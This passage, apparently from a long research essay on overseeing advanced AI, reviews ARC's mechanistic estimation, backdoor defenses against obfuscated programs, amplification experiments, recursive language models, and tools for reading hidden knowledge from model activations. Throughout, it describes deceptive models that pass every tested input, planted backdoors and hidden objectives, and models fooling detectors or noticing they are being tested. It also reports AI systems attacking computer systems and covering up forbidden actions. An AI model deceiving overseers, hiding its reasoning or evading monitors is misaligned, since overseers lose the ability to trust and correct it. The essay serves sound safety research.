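Suppose m is 1,000, and λ is +1 for 520 of the numbers and −1 for the other 480, so the values add up to 40. Someone who relies on sampling divides by m and answers 40/1,000, or 0.04, assuming that the billion other numbers have the same slight surplus of +1s.

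The mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its value for one number is no evidence about its value for another. Each number it hasn't evaluated therefore contributes zero. The values of the 1,000 numbers it has evaluated sum to 40, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Each evaluated number counts only for itself, so even if all 1,000 values had been +1, the estimate would be about one in a million, while the sampler's would be 1. The estimator may evaluate randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

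If the values behave like independent coin tosses, S will typically be about 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003, away from zero. The sampler's typical error is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, which is a thousand times larger. But if λ were +1 for every number, the mechanistic estimator would be wrong by almost 1. ARC replies that such a pattern would have a reason, which somebody could give the estimator as an argument. When Winer wrote, only the first presumption had a proof, but he noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

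The rule matters for oversight because a deceptive model may behave well on every input its developers try. Such a model can exploit any method that relies on those results to predict good behavior on all other inputs.

### What the method can do with random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, layered networks in which each neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights, as they would be before training. They estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve without running the network on any input.

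Their algorithm works out how each layer changes the distribution of values. It summarises the distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure spread and how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

For networks of fixed depth and width n, they proved that the algorithm can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomial functions, but their experiments used the more common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. They checked the estimates against the average of about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with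 four. With eight hidden layers, the versions tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

Rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, and compared their algorithm with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much computation. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000.

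They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

All of this applies to untrained networks. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves a claim for the first step and then shows that it carries over from each step to the next. The next step here would be to update the estimate after every small change that training makes. ARC expects that to be much harder, because training can make a few specific high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm drops most high-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends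 the methods to other random problems, but those don't involve anything trained either.

### Programs that hide how they work

A trained network's structure might also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal nothing beyond what the network does.

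*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem as a game. An attacker writes an ordinary program, f. One input is picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker then writes a second program, f*, that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. She can read the program's code and must decide which pair she received. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could swap the roles of f and f*, and she could do no better than guess.

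With unlimited computing power, she can win reliably if ε is small compared with 1/d. The number d measures how flexible the allowed programs are. It is the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. She draws small samples of the program's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and takes the majority vote of these predictions. If the vote disagrees with the program's own answer, she reports a backdoor.

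A defender with limited time can still defend any class of programs that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But learning isn't always necessary. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, she only has to count the questions. Suppose the tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Then the trigger must lead to an endpoint at least 30 questions deep in f or in f*. A random input gets that deep in f less than one time in a million, so such a long path is good evidence of a backdoor.

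Christiano and colleagues prove, from standard cryptographic assumptions, that for general circuits of moderate size, an attacker can use obfuscation to prevent any fast defender from doing noticeably better than a coin toss. This holds even though the defender has the complete code and, half the time, the trigger itself. The theorem concerns a deliberate attacker and doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces networks like this. But it means that no efficient method can find every backdoor just by studying finished programs.

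The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes tracking a network's structure as it forms during training. An explaining algorithm would run alongside training and add to the explanation whenever the network learned something new. ARC thinks this might take about as much computation as training, which would double the total. Winer gives the example of a model that learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The explanation would include this fact too, so the estimated risk of catastrophe would reflect it even if no human chemist knew it.

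He hopes to build an "epistemically competitive" overseer this way, which is very close to what universality requires. The overseer would have the program's knowledge without any person needing to have it. The approach would also include the training process, as the hopeful argument for universality already required.

The estimator can't always check the explanation. Suppose training tried many random networks and kept one that happened to behave unusually badly. No short argument about the finished network would prove this, so the explanation would have to state it without proof. ARC accepts such statements because the explaining algorithm had access to the search. People then have to trust the explaining algorithm rather than check its output. Nobody has built such an algorithm for a realistic network. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type,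 and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### What is still missing

The algorithm for random networks uses the exact distribution of its inputs, but nobody knows the exact distribution of the requests people send to a chatbot. Nobody could deduce from a network's weights how many users want help with homework and how many want advice about relationships, so somebody has to count. Winer thinks sampling is acceptable here. Training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world that way, unless someone has tampered with the data. Developers could therefore use samples to describe the inputs and study the model mechanistically. ARC has so far spent very little time on the details.

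ARC also lacks a precise meaning for "mechanistic". The rule against generalising from observed behaviour has to cover every component of a network and every complicated object that could be built from it, or a method could still rely on sampling in a disguised form. Winer also suggests breaking a network into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire" with one another. Looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception could arise from how the neurons interact. Without a definition, the Matching Sampling Principle can guide research, but nobody can prove or refute it in general.

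### Somebody still has to define a catastrophe

ARC's plan also needs a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The detector might be a team of AI models that looks for anything suspicious. The estimator calculates how often the detector would label an output catastrophic, and training reduces that frequency.

If the estimate falls to one in a trillion and is correct, it shows only that the detector will almost never raise an alarm. In the vault example, a detector that relies on the camera would not flag a thief who left a convincing picture of the diamond. Training the AI against that detector would reward such tricks, however accurate the estimate. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it.

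It proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy. Developers would get an explanation of why the detector normally raises no alarm, for example because the diamond is there and the camera is pointing at it. They would then flag any input for which it raises no alarm for a different reason, and train the model to avoid those cases as well as alarms. This might catch the thief even if nobody knew how the trick worked. But according to Winer, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

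ARC also has to decide what the detector should flag. This is easy in the diamond example, but Winer also counts it as a catastrophe if a model sabotages the training of its successor and the successor then seizes power. To define sabotage, someone has to be able to tell a harmful change to a training run from an improvement, which seems to require some understanding of the work that people were supposed to be able to leave to the model.

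The definition would have to be a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. Winer doubts that any short list of rules could capture what people value. He would prefer an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. Such an AI must not earn approval by manipulating that future self, and preventing this is a separate technical problem. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the choice of what to align a model to.

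He does allow the function to be slow and impractical, since the estimator is supposed to predict its scores without running it on every output. An ideal tree of people, such as HCH, could in principle define the function, even though nobody could run it. But then it would again matter whether the tree would judge well, and Dai's and Yudkowsky's objections would still apply.

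## Can hard judgements be split into small pieces?

Experiments could partly settle whether a tree of people who each see a small piece of a problem would judge it well. If Christiano's hopeful view is right, the group should come close to the judgement of one person who has seen everything, and surpass it as the tree grows. If Dai's objection is right, splitting will work for tasks whose steps somebody could write down, but adding people won't recover what an expert knows by feel. If obfuscated arguments are common, groups will accept false conclusions even though every step looks plausible. ARC's approach doesn't need such groups to succeed, though repeated failure would strengthen the case for it.

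Failures are hard to interpret because the tree of subtasks might need more people than anyone could hire. One defender of amplification accepted that it might work even if nobody could ever get people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read.

### Tests with people

Christiano tried meta-execution before he published his case for it in 2016. He spent part of a summer on dwimmer, a program whose user answers questions with short commands, such as "view" to open a variable and "ask" to send a question to a helper. The program saves the user's choices as rules and reuses them, and the command "correct" removes a rule that led to a bad step. He calls it a rough prototype in *dwimmer* (paulfchristiano). He came away much more optimistic that people could make decisions this way, but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. These are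 his impressions of his own tool, and he gave no success rates.

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

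One player recalled opening ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step, and spending some ten-minute turns entirely on reading. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a job they could do without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, though someone had to understand the puzzle well enough to define that job.

The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end. Ought has suggested keeping every answer in a tree open to revision, so that one person's error doesn't become permanent. Players in the relay could already revise anything, but finding the faulty line took more than ten minutes.

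Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. It couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame.

Ought's next published experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested judgement more directly. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

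Ought collected 2,722 judgements and compared three versions of each argument:

| What the judges had to go on | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 33 of 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 34 of 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have given the correct verdict about half the time, so the best result, 69%, is a modest improvement. Ought picked the pass marks after seeing the data, and three other choices of pass marks gave between 55% and 67% accuracy on the arguments with subclaims. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The results don't show that the extra level of subclaims helped, although the hopeful view depends on deeper trees doing better.

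Some of the errors look like the ones Dai predicted. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quoted phrases, "rich kids" and "slumming brats", fit teenagers well. The full review makes clear that the activists were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered for any short quotation to contain enough of them.

In other cases the subclaims together didn't support the claim. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and the judges missed this. The second expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation can show that something is missing. At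 one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. Anyone who read the review could find the fault, so these weren't obfuscated arguments.

The experiment treated the verdict of an expert who had read everything as correct, so such a reader would score 100% by definition. The gap between that and 69% is the most direct evidence that splitting a judgement loses something. It isn't strong evidence about large trees, because the trees in the experiment had only one to five steps, and the quotations for each step came to about 200 characters a side. The test was also generous, because people who had read the whole review built the arguments, whereas in meta-execution people who each see only a small part would have to do that too.

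### Tasks that came with their own split

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the full loop of amplification and distillation on a neural network, using five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the network is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to output an item's position after up to 64 shuffles. The position after 64 shuffles can be found by asking where the item is after 32, and then where an item in that position goes after 32 more. Halving the number of shuffles six times leaves a single shuffle, whose result can be looked up.

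The network learned from answers that the amplified system assembled from the network's own replies to easier questions, without ever being given the correct answers. It still learned almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question.

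A short program supplied those examples in place of a person. The researchers wanted tasks whose answers they could check easily, so they chose ones that an ordinary program can solve, and anybody who can write such a program already knows a way to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The results show that a network can learn from a good split when it is given one.

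The trained network also doesn't have to follow the split it learned from. It may learn a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. That would help it compete with other systems, but the overseer would then have to find out what the shortcut relies on.

### Models that call copies of themselves

Language models can now do the splitting themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to process inputs that are too long for a model to read well, or at all. Suppose a user submits a thousand documents and a question. A program stores all of this in a variable and gives the main model only a brief description, such as the length and the opening words. The model then writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it up and sends the pieces to other models. Their answers are stored in new variables, and the main model continues until it has a final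 answer.

This looks a lot like meta-execution, but the details differ:

| | Meta-execution | Recursive Language Models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the long input is | Behind a pointer | In a variable |
| What one helper reads | A few words and some pointers | Up to about 500,000 characters |
| Who chooses the next step | A team of copies, each seeing part of the situation | One main model, which writes a program |
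| Follow-up questions | To the same helper, or an earlier snapshot of it | A fresh call each time |
| Changes to stored data | Nobody can make any | The program can overwrite variables |
| Limit on the work | A budget that each sender shares out | A maximum number of levels of calls |
| Purpose | Keep good judgement and resist attacks | Handle long inputs |

The biggest difference is the size of the pieces, since 500,000 characters is about the length of a novel. A model translating a book this way could give each helper several chapters, so Dai's worry about a translator who sees only two or three words wouldn't apply.

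Some later systems are closer to plain HCH. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the main model reads the full question and writes special markers to hand a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, which returns an answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) works the same way. Each copy sees only its own subproblem and the answers returned to it, but nothing requires the subproblem to be short.

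Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on four kinds of task, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the helper. One version could examine the variable with code but couldn't call any helpers, which separates the benefit of storing the text from the benefit of dividing the judgement. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 reads everything | Variable, no helpers | One level of helpers | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
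| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit into its input. For the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code, and helpers added only three or four points. Helpers mattered much more for the two list tasks, where the system has to make the same small judgement many times. Those tasks divide easily because classifying one entry doesn't require knowledge of the others.

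### Where splitting makes things worse

Qwen3-Coder, an open model, answered 66% of the questions about code correctly without helpers, 56% with one level of helpers and 44% with three. It often made mistakes in the code it wrote, and more levels meant more places where a mistake could spoil the result.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 hard reasoning problems with many interdependent parts. Working recursively raised its score on chess problems from 36.6 to 93.0, but lowered its score on mathematics from 26.0 to 5.6 and on computer science from 40.4 to 11.0. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0 and computer science to 46.0, both higher than without recursion. As in the relay, the work went well once somebody had found a good way to split it.

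*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when it read everything, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text in all 20 trials when it read everything, in 17 with one level and in 14 with two. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one trial, the system was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text and replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

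Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each. Some of the lost marks had little to do with judgement, because Kimi sometimes returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG, from 0 to 42.1 with one level of calls, is also exaggerated, because in the run that scored 0 it had found answers but written them in the wrong format.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and training can teach a model to split work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on about 1,000 examples of recursive work from unrelated tasks, and its scores improved by a median of 28%. Errors in code and formatting may therefore become rare.

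Better models won't necessarily settle Dai's objection, because none of these tests makes an expert work without the context their expertise depends on. The tests show that splitting greatly increases how much text a system can process, especially when the parts are independent. To test whether splitting preserves expertise, someone would have to give a skilled translator smaller and smaller pieces, from chapters to sentences to single words, and measure how the quality of the translation changes. The closest existing test is Ought's work with film reviews, where judgements made from small pieces were much worse than judgements made from the whole.

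### The security claim remains untested

Christiano also hoped that small pieces would make the group harder to attack than any of its members. Nobody seems to have tested this. Zhang and colleagues say that safeguards for their own kind of system remain "highly underexplored".

Shavit (2026), in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, comes closest. Jailbreaks are texts written to make a model break its rules. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, built a detector that cuts a text into overlapping segments, judges each one in a separate model call, and combines the verdicts. GPT-5.2 caught about 60% of the attacks on its own and 98% with this procedure, while false alarms rose only from 1.7% to 2%.

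That is a large improvement at spotting attacks, but it doesn't show that the group is hard to subvert. The helpers read raw pieces of the hostile text, which meta-execution is meant to keep to a minimum. The procedure also decodes disguised text first, so splitting may account for only part of the gain. A determined attacker would study the detector and adapt, but these attacks weren't designed to defeat it, which Shavit acknowledges as a limitation.

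In 2016 Christiano suggested a simple test in which a person directs a computation by meta-execution and tries to reach good decisions without ever encountering some chosen idea, even when the input is hostile. Language models could now play the person's part cheaply. Experimenters could train a model to fail whenever it reads a certain rare phrase, and then build several systems from it:

- one copy that reads the whole input
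- many copies that each read the whole input and vote
- copies that read long pieces, as in Recursive Language Models
- copies that see only a few words and pointers, as in meta-execution

All the systems but the first should get the same amount of computation. The experimenters would first measure how well each system does on harmless tasks, since a system that can't understand its input may be safe only because it is useless. Attackers who know the design would then try to make each system fail, and the experimenters would count how many attempts each failure took. The vote would show whether any benefit comes from small views or just from having more copies.

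The test would have to cover several rounds of amplification and distillation. If an attack on one copy takes 1,000 attempts and an attack on the first group takes 2,000, the difficulty may have doubled, as Christiano hoped, or it may have grown by a fixed 1,000. After three rounds, an attack would take 8,000 attempts if the difficulty doubles each time, but 4,000 if it grows by a fixed amount.

A planted phrase is the easiest kind of weakness to defend against. Attackers should also be allowed to use persuasive arguments, and documents whose instructions work like a program. After each successful attack, the experimenters could check the record to see whether any single copy had behaved badly. *Universality and security amplification* assumes that the group stays corrigible as long as every member does. If an attack succeeded even though every copy did its small job properly, that assumption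 would be false, and making the pieces smaller wouldn't help.

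## Can a model's hidden knowledge be read out?

An overseer who can't assemble an expert's knowledge from many small judgements might be able to get it from the model. A language model turns the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any words. If its answer depends on a fact, the activations or the model's fixed weights must reflect that fact. A tool that put that fact into words would give the overseer the model's knowledge even if nobody could follow how the model had acquired it.

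### Amplified oversight

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts "amplified oversight" first among Google DeepMind's defences against misalignment. The term refers to the aim of having an overseer that knows whatever the AI knew. One of the document's examples of misalignment is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but that stand up to human scrutiny.

This is close to the practical version of universality, in which the overseer can study the program itself. Both allow the overseer to use other AI systems, and both use "know" very broadly. Google DeepMind includes even a model's learned biases, as a sort of instinct, much as Christiano ascribes beliefs to programs that never state any.

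But Google DeepMind's overseer only has to know what bears on the output in question, whereas Christiano's definition covers every bounded quantity. Google DeepMind's approach also only has to work for systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones, and it assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly. Unlike Christiano's argument about rewards, it has a fallback if oversight fails, which is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitor what it does and restrict what it can reach.

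To measure how close a real overseer comes to either goal, experimenters need to know what the model knows. They normally can't be sure of this, so they plant the knowledge in the model themselves.

### Models with a planted secret

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, as a test for people who audit models. Anthropic, where Marks works, still uses this kind of auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a target model that puts chocolate into every recipe, asks for tips, breaks coding conventions and has dozens of other odd habits. The auditor wins only by finding the single motivation behind all of these habits.

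In earlier rounds, some tools for looking inside the model enabled the auditor to win by tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data that had caused it. That fits Christiano's hope that an overseer with the same data could learn the same things. But Anthropic warns that in a real case the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied simpler secrets and compared many ways of getting at them. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny knowing it:

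| Model | What it knows | What the auditor is told | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", for which it gives hints | The model has a secret word | 1 |
| Side constraint | An instruction in its prompt, written in a code called Base64 | The model follows an encoded instruction | 5 |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | The model knows the user's gender | 1 |

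The training data never state the secret word or the user's gender. The models have to infer the word from conversations full of hints, and the gender from advice suited to one gender. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had done this by giving them tasks that required the secret. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models that were given the secret in the prompt. This fits one of Christiano's ways of ascribing a belief to a model, because the model's behaviour depends on the fact.

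The auditor was a smaller language model than the one it investigated, because the models that most need auditing will probably be more capable than their auditors. In the hardest test, someone had already asked the model directly for its secret, and it usually refused to reveal it.

The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. In another, the auditor has the model continue the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. With these methods, the auditor found the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though the gender result is less impressive than it looks because guessing would be right half the time. The secret word was much harder to get because training had strongly suppressed that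 English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. The logit lens takes activations from the middle of the network and shows which words the model would be likely to output next if the computation stopped there. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate features that people or other models can label. Both tools gave the auditor useful clues, except for the secret word, where almost nothing worked when the model had been asked directly.

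Cywiński and colleagues think the reason is that a model can refuse to reveal the secret word without representing it internally. When the model declines, its activations may therefore contain no trace of "gold", even though it retains the word and will use it the next time someone asks for a hint.

The researchers also found two ways such a test can mislead. When they took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, the auditor usually did no better than without them and sometimes did worse, because it followed irrelevant clues. An earlier draft had also greatly overstated how well the tools found the secret word. Almost all the training examples had been about the secret, which left traces of it throughout the model's activations. Much of the tools' apparent advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

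### Turning activity into words

Somebody still has to interpret a list of likely words or labelled features, whereas newer tools produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles worked in settings unlike those they had trained on, and they matched or beat the best earlier tools on auditing tests.

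Anthropic's natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original numbers from the description alone. For example, if the activation comes from a conversation in which the user is evidently a nurse, the description "the user is probably a nurse" lets the reconstructor get closer to the original than "someone is asking a question" would. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions become more informative as training continues.

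In the auditing game, an auditor with this tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, without seeing the data that had implanted it. Without the tool, the auditor found it less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of looking inside the model.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the audit still fails about 87% of the time. Repeating it could help. If every attempt were independent and succeeded 13% of the time, 20 attempts would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.87²⁰) of including at least one success. But on average, only two or three of the 20 reports would be right. The experimenters in the game can pick those out because they planted the motivation. In a real audit, where nobody knows the answer, somebody would have to test each proposed motivation against the model's behaviour.

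Anthropic has also used the tool on models in which nobody had planted anything. One test checked whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the tool's descriptions showed signs that the model thought it was being tested, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

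The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But staged problems contain signs that they are staged, and the verbalizer might be describing signs the model has detected in the text rather than a belief that the model acts on.

### A readable translation can be wrong

Some of the descriptions are false. In one case the verbalizer reported a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the text. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the text, but the verbalizer's claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

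One reason for this caution is that the training rewards reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. If the verbalizer wrote "the user is calm" whenever the activation represented suspicion, and the reconstructor had learned to turn those words back into the numbers for suspicion, the pair would score perfectly while the overseer read the opposite of the truth. Such a complete reversal is unlikely because both halves begin as copies of a model already able to use English, but smaller shifts in meaning would be hard to notice.

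The verbalizer can also leave out facts. If a fact makes only a small difference to the activation, omitting it barely lowers the score, even if it matters a lot to people.

A description's fluency is also weak evidence that it is accurate. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because researchers had another model write the first training examples by imagining what a model's thoughts would sound like. A penalty in later training then preserved that style.

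An overseer was to believe Christiano's bridging hypotheses only if they matched things she already knew, such as whether a door was open. Reconstruction instead shows that the description carries information about the activation, but someone still has to check that the words mean what they usually mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their main cases, partly by using other interpretability techniques. An overseer would need such checks for whatever she relies on. Even running the tool over a whole long transcript is impractical, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

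Training a reader on the kind of material it is supposed to read may not help either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on models that play the secret-word game. After further training on activations of this kind, an oracle could stop detecting particular concepts instead of getting better at reading these activations. If such an oracle didn't report a concept, an overseer might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using it.

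### The position in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the previous year. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by taking them apart into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in notable ways, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

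Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring the results.

Lindsey also worries that the alternatives to inspecting activations are getting worse. Monitors usually read a model's actions and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models could without writing out its reasoning, so more of what an overseer needs to know may never appear in text. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI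 had expected.

Some researchers are more hopeful that models can be fully explained. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire announced that most neurons in very large models can now be understood. In a preliminary audit of one open model, he estimated that about 90% of the directions in which neurons respond have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important result but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Labels on neurons would be like labels on the rows of Christiano's matrix. They would make the program's beliefs much easier for an overseer to find, but she would still have to work out how thousands of labelled parts combine into a conclusion.

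Methods for reading a model's intermediate steps are also steadily improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an early result on a lens that more reliably shows the intermediate concepts a model uses to reach an answer.

Models' suspicion of being tested complicates all these experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge decides whether the model's suspicion shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43%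 of transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This suggests that suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI suspects that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for, so an overseer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the results. Reading the model's activations during a staged test doesn't avoid the problem, because the model may suspect the test, and what it represents then could differ from what it represents in real use.

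### From one planted fact to everything a model knows

These experiments show that a weaker auditor can sometimes extract a fact from a stronger model that denies knowing it. Christiano's proposals require at least this ability, and dominance requires far more.

An audit that finds no hidden motivation in a model is weak evidence that there is none if the audit usually misses them. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and her audit detects one 13% of the time when it exists and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to 0.087/(0.087 + 0.9), or about 8.8%, whereas a positive finding would raise it to 100%.

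Cywiński and colleagues also helped their auditors a great deal by telling them what kind of secret to look for. An auditor who knows that the secret is the user's gender has only two answers to choose between. But nobody will tell an overseer that a model has detected a fault in the login system, or that she should ask about it.

People can also state planted secrets in a few words, because people chose them. Experiments with a secret like "gold" therefore can't test the case where a model's concepts have no short translation into human ones. Cywiński and colleagues add that a secret that arises naturally during long training may be spread more widely through the network than one planted in a single short round.

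Dominance also depends on how confident the model is. A tool may show that the model takes the user to be a woman without showing whether it is 60% or 95% sure. One of the tools Cywiński and colleagues tried sometimes produced words for both genders at once, which leaves the auditor to guess how strongly the model favors one over the other.

### A test closer to the definition

A better experiment would use knowledge that the model picked up by itself, and would score probabilities. Experimenters could simulate a company network and keep a full record of events, including which machines intruders control and which alarms they have disabled. They would then train a model to predict the network's logs. The logs would never record that an alarm had been disabled, but a good predictor might infer this from missing entries.

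The overseer would get the model, its training data, any tools she likes and a limited amount of computation, perhaps twice what the training took. The experimenters would wait until she had finished preparing, then draw several thousand questions from their record, such as "Was the alarm on machine 14 working at noon?" She would answer each with a probability.

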